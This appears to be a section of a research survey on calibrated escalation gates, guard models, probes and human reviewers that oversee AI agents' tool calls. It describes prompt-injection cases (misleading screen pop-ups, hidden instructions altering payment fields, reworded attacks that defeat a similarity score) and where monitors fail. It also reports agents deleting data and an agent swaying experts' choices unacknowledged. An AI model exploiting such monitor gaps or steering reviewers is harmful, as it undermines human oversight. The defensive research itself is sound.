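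A probe can be used to check a proposed tool call before it runs. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect incorrect calls, such as one with a plausible but wrong value. They ran 18 models on 750 examples each and analysed the probes only for models that were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and they worked best in the middle and later layers of large models. Many still had an AUROC above 0.75 on types of error that were not in their training data.

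These are among the better results for a score available before an action, but they still imply many interruptions. When set to catch 90 per cent of wrong calls, the probes also flagged about 34 per cent of correct calls from models with 70 billion parameters and 50 to 60 per cent from models with about 8 billion. The examples were also short and clearly specified, unlike much of an agent's daily work.

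A probe may also detect something other than danger. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) notes that a model's internal activity reveals whether it is about to use a tool, even with no attacker present. A probe trained on attacked and normal runs might learn to detect upcoming tool use instead. The paper also cites a probe by Fomin and colleagues that separated its constructed examples perfectly but missed all 342 test cases in which the model went on to act unsafely. In the paper's own experiments, a classifier trained on the text alone did as well as the retrained probes.

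Another option is a separate model trained to judge risk, often called a guard model. CORA's gate for phone agents includes a trained risk model, and Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model as a classifier. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, tested three open guard models on pairs of recordings with identical messages and actions. Only the tool's description differed, making the action safe in one recording and unsafe in the other. The guards ranked these pairs no better than chance, though they ranked more than 70 per cent of pairs correctly when the difference lay in openly harmful content. Their internal activity did contain the information missing from their judgements, and a simple reading of it ranked up to 94 per cent of the tool pairs correctly.

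Jiao and Anderson then trained probes on recordings from six agent-safety benchmarks. They measured macro-F1, which combines missed dangers and false alarms and gives the safe and unsafe classes equal weight. The best existing guard scored 62.3 out of 100, a simple probe 80.7 and a more elaborate one 86.2. When they tested on each benchmark after leaving it out of training, the elaborate probe fell to 65.7, against 61.1 for the guard. Most of its lead therefore depended on having labelled examples from the same benchmark. Fine-tuning a whole model on the same data did about as well as the probe. When an operator adds a new tool, the score will probably be closer to 65.7 until there are labelled examples of its use.

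### Training the model to hold back

Developers can also train a model to abstain by itself, without a score or an external gate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared this with thresholds on a confidence score, using three models and three sets of factual questions. They made each pair of methods answer the same share of questions, *c*, and split the resulting error rate into parts:

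error rate = *r*/*c* − *A* − *D*(1 − *c*)/*c*.

Here *r* is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. *A* is the net share of answers that training corrected, and *D* is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

A score based on token probabilities gave an average *D* of 59.5 per cent. Semantic entropy raised it to 84.6 per cent, and TruthRL, a method that trains models to abstain, reached 84.3 per cent. If a model is wrong on 30 per cent of questions and answers 70 per cent of them, replacing token probabilities with semantic entropy cuts its error rate from about 17 to 7 per cent. TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at identifying its own errors. Its remaining advantage came from learning to answer better, as measured by *A*, which averaged 5.1 percentage points.

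Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and then applied a threshold to a probe's score. At the same answer rates, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention methods. The threshold also remained adjustable after training, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining usually moved its answer rate by less than five points. Calibration requires a threshold that an operator can move, so this result favours keeping the decision outside the model. The experiment covered only factual questions, not actions. Accuracy training also often weakened the model's own confidence signals, which is a reason to refit a score after every update.

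### Caper

All the scores so far are based on judging an action before anyone knows what it does. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes the command `make clean && make`. What `clean` deletes depends on the Makefile, a file of instructions in the project folder. It might delete only the build folder, which the next command recreates, or it might delete the source code and its entire history. A gate that reads only the command has to treat both cases the same way.

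Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs the command first and decides afterwards whether to allow it. The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and no network access. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, runs the command and records what it does, without showing the agent the output. It condenses the record into a short list of effects, such as changed files, passwords read and attempted network connections. A language model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and passes on the output, so the command runs only once. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

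In one test, the user asked for a database migration, but the command for it also deleted three tables. Caper recorded the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approving model blocked the command. The agent then read the instructions behind the command, made a backup and ran only the migration script.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two benchmarks. SABER, which another team created, has 682 tasks in which a legitimate request can lead to harm, such as a leaked credential. With Caper, 6.7 per cent of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 per cent for the other systems and 19.7 per cent with no approval step. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. With Caper, 7.8 per cent of these ended in harm, compared with 35.3 to 94.1 per cent for the others.

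Each dangerous YoloFS-Ext task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked one of the 102 twins (1.0 per cent), though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 5 per cent. To find out where this precision came from, Wu and colleagues gave the same approving model different information.

| Information given to the approving model | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
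|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the model still blocked most of the safe twins because it could not be sure they were safe. Observing the effects removed nearly all of these false blocks but did not make up for a weak approver. With a less capable model, adding the observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9 to 4.9 per cent, while harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 per cent.

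The SABER result is a fairer guide to ordinary use than the YoloFS-Ext result, because Wu and colleagues built YoloFS-Ext themselves and hiding the harm inside a tool favours a system that runs the tool. Caper's lead on SABER was smaller. Agents there safely completed 48.6 per cent of the tasks with Caper and 57.4 per cent with no approval step, although more runs with Caper ended in a harmless refusal. The delay was modest. A decision took about three seconds, roughly the same as without the record of effects, and the container added half a second for an allowed command and a second and a half for a blocked one.

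### Rollback as an alternative to asking

An agent has less reason to ask before taking an action that an operator can undo. With a $2 review and a $10,000 loss, Chow's rule put the threshold for escalation at a probability of one in 5,000. If a rollback reduces the loss to $1 of wasted time, the threshold becomes 2 / 1 = 2, which no probability can reach, because the review costs more than it could save.

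This assumes that someone notices the damage in time. If one harmful action in ten goes unnoticed until it is too late to undo, the average loss is about $1,000 and the threshold is one in 500. Rollback then allows ten times as much risk per action as before, but the riskiest actions still need a review. Missed damage is a practical concern, because Caper's approving model blocked the harmful command in only 84.3 per cent of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks.

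*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user reviews them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and return to an earlier state. When the work is done, the user accepts or discards the accumulated changes, so one decision can replace a prompt for every command. YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent opens their home folder, because undoing a file change does not undo the exposure of a secret the agent has read.

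In Wu and colleagues' comparison, YoloFS relied on the agent to notice and reverse its own damage. The agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. This is evidence against leaving the clean-up to the agent that caused the damage, but it is weaker evidence about YoloFS as designed, since a user reviewing the changes might have caught a deleted file.

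Rollback cannot undo anything that has left the sandbox. On SABER, 21.2 per cent of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, about the same as with no approval, and Wu and colleagues point out that a credential cannot be recalled once sent. Caper avoids this by cutting off the network during the trial run, but many useful commands need a network. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a stand-in that records each request and returns a placeholder. The record would show the approving model an attempted payment before any money moved, but not how the real bank would have responded.

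A trial run can also miss harm that comes later. A program may behave differently on another day, and a malicious one can detect the sandbox and wait, or spread its damage over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to Caper. Even when harm is accidental, rollback suits an agent that edits files on one machine far better than one that sends emails, pays invoices or changes other companies' records. Almost everything the second agent does takes effect on systems that the operator can't restore from a snapshot.

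## Calibrated gates tested on robots and software agents

Adding a threshold to a risk score turns it into a gate that controls which actions run. Researchers first set such thresholds statistically for household robots, whose main difficulty was working out what a person wanted. Later work covered phone agents, tool calls and medical images.

### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask about an ambiguous instruction. For example, a robot told to put the bowl in the microwave may see two bowls, one plastic and one metal, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

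A language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, then writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. The probabilities the model gives to the letters A to E serve as confidence scores. Scoring single letters avoids a bias against long sentences, which tend to get low probabilities however sensible they are.

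The developer sets the threshold using calibration scenarios in which the correct option is known. They record the model's confidence in the correct option for each scenario and sort these values from lowest to highest. With *N* scenarios and an acceptable error rate of ε, the threshold is the value in position ε(*N* + 1), rounded down. In a new situation, the robot acts if the model's confidence is at or above the threshold for exactly one option, and otherwise asks a person.

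Suppose there are 19 calibration scenarios and ε is 15 per cent. Since 0.15 × (19 + 1) = 3, the threshold is the third-lowest value. If the lowest four values are 0.04, 0.11, 0.22 and 0.31, the threshold is 0.22. A user says "Put the Coke in the drawer please" in a kitchen with two drawers. The options below come from an example in the paper, but the confidence scores are invented.

| Option | Confidence | In the set? |
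|---|---|---|
| Pick up the Coke and put it in the top drawer | 0.46 | Yes |
| Pick up the Coke and put it in the bottom drawer | 0.34 | Yes |
| Pick up the Coke | 0.12 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | No |
| Pick up the Pepsi | 0.03 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which drawer to use. If the user had named the top drawer, that option might have scored 0.90, and the robot would have acted without asking.

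The chance that the correct option scores below the threshold is at most 3 in 20, or 15 per cent, by the same ranking argument as in conformal risk control. If the person always picks the correct option when the set contains it, the robot gets the right plan at least 85 per cent of the time. For tasks with several steps, each scenario's value is the lowest confidence the correct option received at any step, so one threshold covers the whole task.

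Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. They set the threshold for an error rate of about 11 per cent so that the actual rate would stay under 15 per cent for 99 per cent of calibration sets.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots against a method that never asked and one called Simple Set, which added options in order of confidence until their total confidence passed a chosen level. They tuned that level so that Simple Set produced about as many correct plans as KnowNo, so the two differed mainly in how often they asked. In the sorting task, a robot arm divided three toy foods between two plates according to a person's tastes, only some of which the model knew. In the kitchen task, a mobile robot moved objects from a counter or threw them away.

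| Task and target | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for correct plans and asked less often than Simple Set, but it still asked in most tasks, partly because Ren and colleagues made many instructions ambiguous on purpose. In simulation, with a target of 85 per cent, the robot asked in 18 per cent of tasks when the user gave an object an unusual name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. It asked in 69 per cent when the user left a direction vague and in 79 per cent when they left a number vague.

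The guarantee also gives little information about how often the robot is wrong when it acts without asking. In the kitchen, the robot acted without asking in 33 per cent of tasks, and its plan was wrong in 13 per cent of all tasks. If every wrong plan came when it didn't ask, it was wrong in 39 per cent of the tasks where it acted without asking. The guarantee would allow this because, like the marginal harm rate, it counts errors as a share of all tasks.

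The guarantee still held with a weaker model, but the robot had to ask more often. Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E regardless of the options. The plan was still correct in 87 per cent of kitchen tasks, but the robot would have asked in 86 per cent of them instead of 67 per cent.

A robot using KnowNo asks for missing information, not for permission. KnowNo's error rate counts every wrong plan equally, whether the robot puts a Coke in the wrong drawer or a metal bowl in the microwave. To limit fires, an operator would need to calibrate on harm instead of on whether the plan was correct.

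### Asking for an answer or for physical help

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever plan it chooses. In the kitchen, about one correct plan in eight failed because the robot could not complete it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering.

The robot arm's control program proposes ten possible motions. A second model predicts what the camera would see after each one, and a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes each predicted outcome in words. After merging duplicates, the system asks a vision-language model which outcome matches the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. It then forms a conformal set, as KnowNo does. If the set holds a single motion, the robot carries it out. If it holds several options, the robot asks what the user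 meant. If it holds only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to guide the arm by remote control, and a small add-on model learns from the corrections.

A vision-language model asked directly for probabilities tends to be overconfident. Suppose the user asks for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten motions would put it in the right-hand hole. The model is likely to choose that hole and ignore the possibility that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore had the model first list the user's possible meanings and their probabilities, then judge how well each outcome fitted each meaning. An outcome's final score is the sum of its fit with each meaning, weighted by that meaning's probability.

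*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* also differs from KnowNo in requiring the set to contain every acceptable option, not just one. If the user says only "put the cup in a bin" and there are two bins, this rule makes the robot show both choices instead of guessing.

Yuan and colleagues calibrated with 80 pairs of starting positions and instructions, half of them ambiguous, and aimed for 85 per cent. They then tested each task with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. The results below are for putting a cup into a "clean" or a "dirty" bin.

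| Method | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Control program alone | 35% | 35% |
| Uncalibrated choice among motions | 80% | 50% |
| Calibrated choice, with questions | 85% | 65% |
| The same, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% |

Choosing among motions accounted for most of the gain on clear instructions, while asking questions helped mainly with ambiguous ones. In two harder tasks, final success averaged 72.5 per cent for inserting a block into a hole and 67.5 per cent for placing a simulated nut on a peg. Yuan and colleagues attribute these lower figures to poor predictions of contact between objects. The guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct.

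A success rate does not distinguish a wrong action from a justified request for help, since neither counts as a success. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* reports them separately in its appendix. With ambiguous instructions, the uncalibrated system did the wrong thing in eight of 20 cup tasks. The calibrated system did so in two and rightly asked for physical help in five. After learning from corrections, it succeeded in three more tasks, but it also stopped asking for physical help, and wrong actions rose from two to four, an increase that the success rate alone would not have shown. These counts are too small to establish a trend.

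The method also reduced physical help. In the cup task, a person controlled the arm for 6 per cent of the steps. The figure was 10 per cent when a person watched constantly and stepped in at will, and 16 per cent when the robot asked whenever several copies of its control program disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted each spoken question as a single step, which favours a method that asks questions.

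With only 40 test cases, a measured rate of 85 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The test instructions also came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the experiment tested new motions and starting positions but not new wordings.

### CORA

CORA, a gate for phone agents by Feng and colleagues, is closer to an escalation policy for software. An agent that taps, types and swipes can send a payment or grant access to private photos, and CORA checks each proposed action before the agent takes it.

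Its risk model, called the Guardian, is a fine-tuned vision-language model with 9 billion parameters. It takes in the user's goal, the current screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. Feng and colleagues trained it on 1,588 examples, about half of them harmful, weighting the harmful ones three times as heavily as the safe ones. The conformal formula then sets the threshold. They also keep the user's goal fixed, which they call Goal-Lock, so a pop-up telling the agent to contact "customer service" counts only as evidence about the screen, not as an instruction.

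An action above the threshold goes to a second model, the Diagnostician, which writes a short explanation and chooses one of three responses. If the user's request is harmful, the Diagnostician should abort the task. If text on the screen is meant to mislead the agent, it should ask the user to confirm, which is the only response that escalates the action to a person. If the agent has made a mistake, such as choosing the wrong recipient, the Diagnostician should have it reflect and try again.

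Feng and colleagues tested the threshold on 1,075 held-out actions with a risk budget of 5 per cent. The gate allowed 89.95 per cent of the actions to run, and harmful actions that ran made up 2.42 per cent of the total. The paper confuses this marginal harm rate with the selective rate, which is the harmful share of only the actions that ran. The confusion matters little here, because the selective rate was 2.69 per cent, which is also within the budget.

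Conformal risk control normally uses nearly all of its budget, so a harm rate of half the budget suggests that many scores tied or that the test actions differed from the calibration actions. At a fixed threshold of 0.7, Goal-Lock reduced the harm rate from 5.58 to 1.30 per cent. Giving the risk model the proposed action made little difference at the calibrated threshold. A version given only the situation ran 90.23 per cent of actions with 2.70 per cent harm, almost the same as the full version.

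The second model may have weakened the guarantee. In a separate test with the same sample size and threshold, the system with the Diagnostician ran 93.30 per cent of actions, and harm rose to 5.67 per cent, above the budget. The Diagnostician probably released some of the actions that the threshold had stopped. If both tests used the same actions, it released about 36 more, about 35 of them harmful. The conformal proof covers only the threshold, so an operator who adds a later step that can release actions has to calibrate the combined system.

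Feng and colleagues also built a benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful and 150 normal tasks. The harmful tasks cover 29 apps and are split equally among harmful requests, misleading screen content and mistakes by the agent. People wrote the tasks separately from the calibration data, so the benchmark tests CORA under new conditions, where the bound is not guaranteed to hold. The next table compares CORA with AutoGLM, the phone agent it protects, and three simpler safeguards on the harmful tasks.

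| Method | Harmful steps run, share of all steps | Harmful steps run, share of steps run | "Goal achievement" | "Over-intervention" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM alone | 3.58% | 6.42% | 44.44% | 1.58% |
| With a safety prompt | 4.30% | 7.51% | 45.45% | 3.85% |
| With keyword rules | 24.37% | 22.59% | 47.47% | 46.15% |
| With a second model as critic | 4.30% | 7.97% | 46.46% | 3.85% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 5.34% | 79.80% | 19.23% |

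CORA did not lower the marginal harm rate, which was 3.58 per cent for the unprotected agent and 4.37 per cent with CORA. When Feng and colleagues gave harmful and normal tasks equal weight, the rates were 1.79 and 2.19 per cent. They argue for CORA because it scored far higher on goal achievement than the other methods while keeping harm near their level.

That measure is hard to interpret. The main text describes it as whether the system intervened correctly in each task, while the appendix defines it as the share of steps that ran. The published figures also contradict the appendix's definitions. With the keyword rules, for instance, the marginal harm rate is higher than the selective harm rate, which is impossible under those definitions. The 79.80 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the agent completed more of its work.

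AndroidWorld, a public benchmark of ordinary phone tasks, measures task completion directly. AutoGLM completed six of 20 tasks alone and eight with CORA. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, but there was no sign that the gate hindered the agent. CORA increased the average time per step slightly, from 20.5 to 21.4 seconds.

"Over-intervention" counts every step that goes to the Diagnostician, whether or not the step was harmful. On the normal tasks, this happened in only 0.42 per cent of steps. But the Diagnostician can also abort or send the agent back to think instead of asking a person, so the figure does not measure how often CORA would interrupt someone.

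On MobileRisk, another team's benchmark, CORA caught 76.5 per cent of risky cases but also flagged 53.9 per cent of safe ones. The critic caught 28.6 per cent and flagged 9.8 per cent. The paper emphasises the F1 score, which combines missed risks and false alarms and was 66.4 for CORA and 19.1 for the critic. These scores are not comparable, because the reported rates imply that about half of the cases were risky in CORA's test and only about 5 per cent in the critic's. If half of the critic's cases had been risky, the same error rates would have given it an F1 score of about 41.

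Feng and colleagues used a language model to label harm in Phone-Harm, after checking it against human labels on part of the data. For two of the three kinds of harm, the model's instructions were to answer "no" when the evidence was insufficient, which avoids false alarms but may leave some harm uncounted.

### Budgets for the fields of a tool call

CORA approves or stops a whole action, whereas *Beyond Aggregate Risk* applies role-specific thresholds to individual fields of a tool call. A hidden instruction may change the account number in a payment but not the amount.

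The score is a value's similarity to untrusted material, such as an email the agent has read, minus its similarity to the user's request. An account number that appears in the email but not in the request therefore gets a high score. The AUROC for destination fields was only 0.71, but the thresholds still kept harmful destination fields to 0.3 per cent or less, against a budget of 2 per cent. Because the score was weak, the thresholds stopped more harmless fields.

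The gate often doesn't need to block the whole call, since it can replace a suspicious value with one from a trusted source. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* estimated the effect this would have on recorded runs of six language models.

| Defence | Tasks with a successful attack | Tasks completed | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0.0% |
| One calibrated threshold | 6.0% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
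| Fixed threshold for each field | 2.1% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Calibrated threshold for each role | 0.0% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

With role-specific thresholds, replacing values raised the completion rate from 9.9 to 25.2 per cent. The fixed threshold, which has no guarantee, let through a few attacks but completed more tasks and disturbed far fewer harmless fields. An operator who could tolerate attacks succeeding in about 2 per cent of attacked tasks might reasonably prefer it. The comparison is approximate because the fixed-threshold defence is a simplified imitation of PACT, an existing system.

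The paper also tested how much of the protection came from conformal calibration and how much from treating roles separately. It set thresholds under one set of conditions and applied them under eight others, with different models or attacks. Role-specific thresholds stayed within a 2 per cent budget in all eight, with or without conformal calibration. A single conformal threshold met the budget in 57.5 per cent of conditions on average. After recalibration on newly labelled data, role-specific conformal thresholds met it in 97.5 per cent of conditions and ordinary role-specific thresholds in 89.4 per cent. Most of the robustness therefore came from separating the roles, and conformal calibration added a smaller benefit after recalibration.

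The role-specific conformal thresholds also carried over to unfamiliar tools. When calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four tool groups and tested on the fourth, they stayed within budget in all 24 combinations of model and tool group, while a single fixed threshold did so in 14. This is better evidence that the thresholds would work under new conditions than a random split of the data would be, though the attacks still came from the same benchmark.

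Rewording the attacks so that the attacker's exact value no longer appeared in the text lowered the similarity score's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. A fixed threshold then let through harmful destination fields at an average rate of 4.8 per cent, and 60 per cent in the worst case. Recalibrated role-specific thresholds brought the rate down to 0.04 per cent, within the budget, but only by changing or blocking 84 per cent of harmless fields.

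The paper replayed recordings instead of running the agents again, so none of these results shows how an agent would respond to a changed value or a blocked call.

### CRC-Router

There are far more labelled cases for medical images than for agents. *CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, labelled for 14 findings such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. For each finding, the system either accepts the computer's prediction or escalates the case to a stronger model or an expert.

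Five neural networks analyse each X-ray. The router uses their outputs to compute the average predicted probability and three measures of uncertainty, including how much the networks disagree. It also measures how unusual the image looks. A small network, trained separately for each finding, turns these five numbers into an estimated chance that the prediction is wrong. The conformal formula then sets a threshold for each finding, with a limit of 5 per cent on predictions that are both accepted and wrong.

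Li and colleagues used half of the X-rays to train the main networks, an eighth to train the risk models, another eighth (about 14,000) to set the thresholds, and the last quarter to test the system. They chose the other methods' thresholds so that all of them accepted about the same share of predictions.

| Method | Predictions accepted | Accepted and wrong | Findings within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
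| Accept everything | 100% | 9.2% | 4 of 14 |
| Highest predicted probability | 91.0% | 4.5% | 7 of 14 |
| Disagreement between networks | 91.1% | 6.5% | 7 of 14 |
| Conformal prediction | 91.1% | 4.7% | 10 of 14 |
| CRC-Router | 91.3% | 3.9% | 13 of 14 |

The averages fairly compare how well each method finds errors. The last column favours CRC-Router, because only CRC-Router had thresholds set for a 5 per cent limit on each finding. The predicted probability contributed most to the router's score. The router could accept only 85.1 per cent of predictions without it, compared with 88.2 per cent without the networks' disagreement.

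The one failure was collapsed lung, at 5.9 per cent. With 14,000 independent calibration cases, chance alone would rarely cause such an excess. For the ten findings where accepting everything would have exceeded the budget, the rates ranged from 3.5 to 5.9 per cent, a wider spread than independent cases should give. The calibration and test images may have differed, or repeated X-rays of the same patients may have made the sample less informative than its size suggests.

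The router escalated almost no cases for the four findings that were already within the error budget. One was hernia, where accepting everything gave an error rate of 1.1 per cent. As with rare database deletions, a system could stay within the budget while missing every patient with a rare disease. The budget also counts a missed collapsed lung and a false alarm as equal errors, so a hospital would need a separate limit on missed disease.

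Li and colleagues then added the router to MedRAX, an agent that reads chest X-rays using several tools. When MedRAX's language model decided when to escalate, it accepted 62.9 per cent of predictions, and 5.7 per cent of all predictions were accepted and wrong. With the router, using MedRAX's own image classifier, these figures were 81.5 and 4.8 per cent. Only seven of the 14 findings were within budget, the same number as before. Replacing the classifier with the five networks raised that to 13.

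The improvement was much larger on CheXpert, a different collection of chest X-rays. MedRAX alone accepted 65.6 per cent of predictions, with 20.9 per cent accepted and wrong. With the router, calibrated on 2,000 CheXpert images, 68.4 per cent were accepted, with 4.6 per cent accepted and wrong. Nine of 12 findings were within budget, up from four, but the rate of accepted errors for pneumonia rose from 1.4 to 6.3 per cent. A few failures among 12 findings are unsurprising, since the bound holds only on average over calibration sets.

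### What the experiments have in common

Ren and colleagues assumed in their robot experiments that people answer correctly, which they list as a limitation of their method. Their kitchen robot asked for help in 67 per cent of tasks and got the right plan in 87 per cent. If people had answered wrongly one time in ten, the success rate would have fallen to between 80 and 82 per cent, below the target of 85.

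The tests of phone agents, tool calls and X-rays involved no reviewers, so escalated cases were counted as causing no error. In CRC-Router's test, experts would have received 8.7 per cent of predictions. If they had misjudged a fifth of those difficult cases, total errors would have risen from 3.9 to 5.6 per cent, above the 5 per cent limit. Separate experiments examine how often real reviewers make such mistakes.

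All five systems also had labels that an operator rarely gets. Ren and colleagues generated each robot task from a known goal, and the attacks on tool calls had known targets, so a program could identify which fields the attacker had changed. In daily use, a person may never say which drawer they meant, and a payment to the wrong account may go unnoticed.

In most of the tests, the calibration cases also closely resembled the test cases. The kitchen tasks came from the same generator, the cup instructions from the same list, and the X-rays from the same collection. The exceptions were Phone-Harm and the tests of tool calls with new models, tools or attacks, where the results show how a threshold performed without a guarantee.

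## Experiments on human reviewers and the cost of asking them

An escalation prevents harm only if the reviewer rejects the harmful action. The cost rule was based on the assumption that reviewers always do, and most tests of calibrated gates did not include reviewers. In experiments where people approved or rejected an agent's actions, the reviewer catch rate (the share of dangerous actions they rejected) ranged from about 14 to 76 per cent.

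### Anthropic's test of 1,053 reviewers

The lowest figure comes from the largest experiment, which Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved or rejected the commands that Claude Code proposed. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's decision. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

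The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed only six that they rejected. The remaining figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
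| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the gate had escalated the 937 dangerous commands it flagged instead of blocking them, these testers would have approved 800, and the 116 that the classifier allowed would have run without a prompt. That means 916 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (87 per cent) would have run, compared with 116 (11 per cent) if the gate had blocked everything it flagged. Asking the testers to check the commands that the classifier allowed would have stopped only six more. The calculation assumes that people would treat prompts the same way if they appeared only for suspicious commands, but they might look harder at these rarer prompts.

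Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when to swap in the command. If it did not, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest, and fatigue would explain only part of the drop.

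The experiment has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad approval than a developer would. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped in this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. It did not test less frequent prompts, or prompts that explained what a command would do. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the commands.

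### Rare dangers and reliable machines

Psychologists found similar lapses before there were AI agents. In 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its hand, and they missed more jumps after the first half-hour. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewing an agent's requests combines both conditions, since the prompts keep coming and very few are dangerous.

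*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reviews earlier research on how people monitor reliable automation less closely and accept its recommendations without looking for evidence of their own. The second tendency is called automation bias. In the paper's own experiment, 36 people worked on Python programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

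A dangerous command in an approval prompt is usually a silent defect in this sense, because nothing has gone wrong yet. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees became careful again only after an AI system cited a nonexistent article. A reviewer who approves a harmful action may get no such warning until the damage becomes apparent.

Expertise does not reliably protect against automation bias. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers were less likely to catch hard-to-detect cancers when they had assistance, though six readers are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

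Some reviewers approve too many actions because the prompt leaves out information they need. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. At least six reports involved both problems.

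*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving rather than increased trust. A tool that stopped asking about a kind of command because the user had approved it 50 times could therefore be learning from the user's least careful decisions.

### When the agent makes the case for its own choice

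Approval prompts often come with the agent's reasons. An Anthropic study, which the company summarised in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), tested how strongly an agent's arguments influence people who know the subject. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to use Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each specialist had to make four analytical choices, each with two defensible options, and then recommend expanding or ending the programme. One choice was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

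For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the participants did not know about the coin flip. They chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. Afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

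The influence was weaker on the final recommendation. The coin flip for that choice shifted it by 17 percentage points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's positions on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. An approval prompt at the end of a task would have come too late to undo much of this influence.

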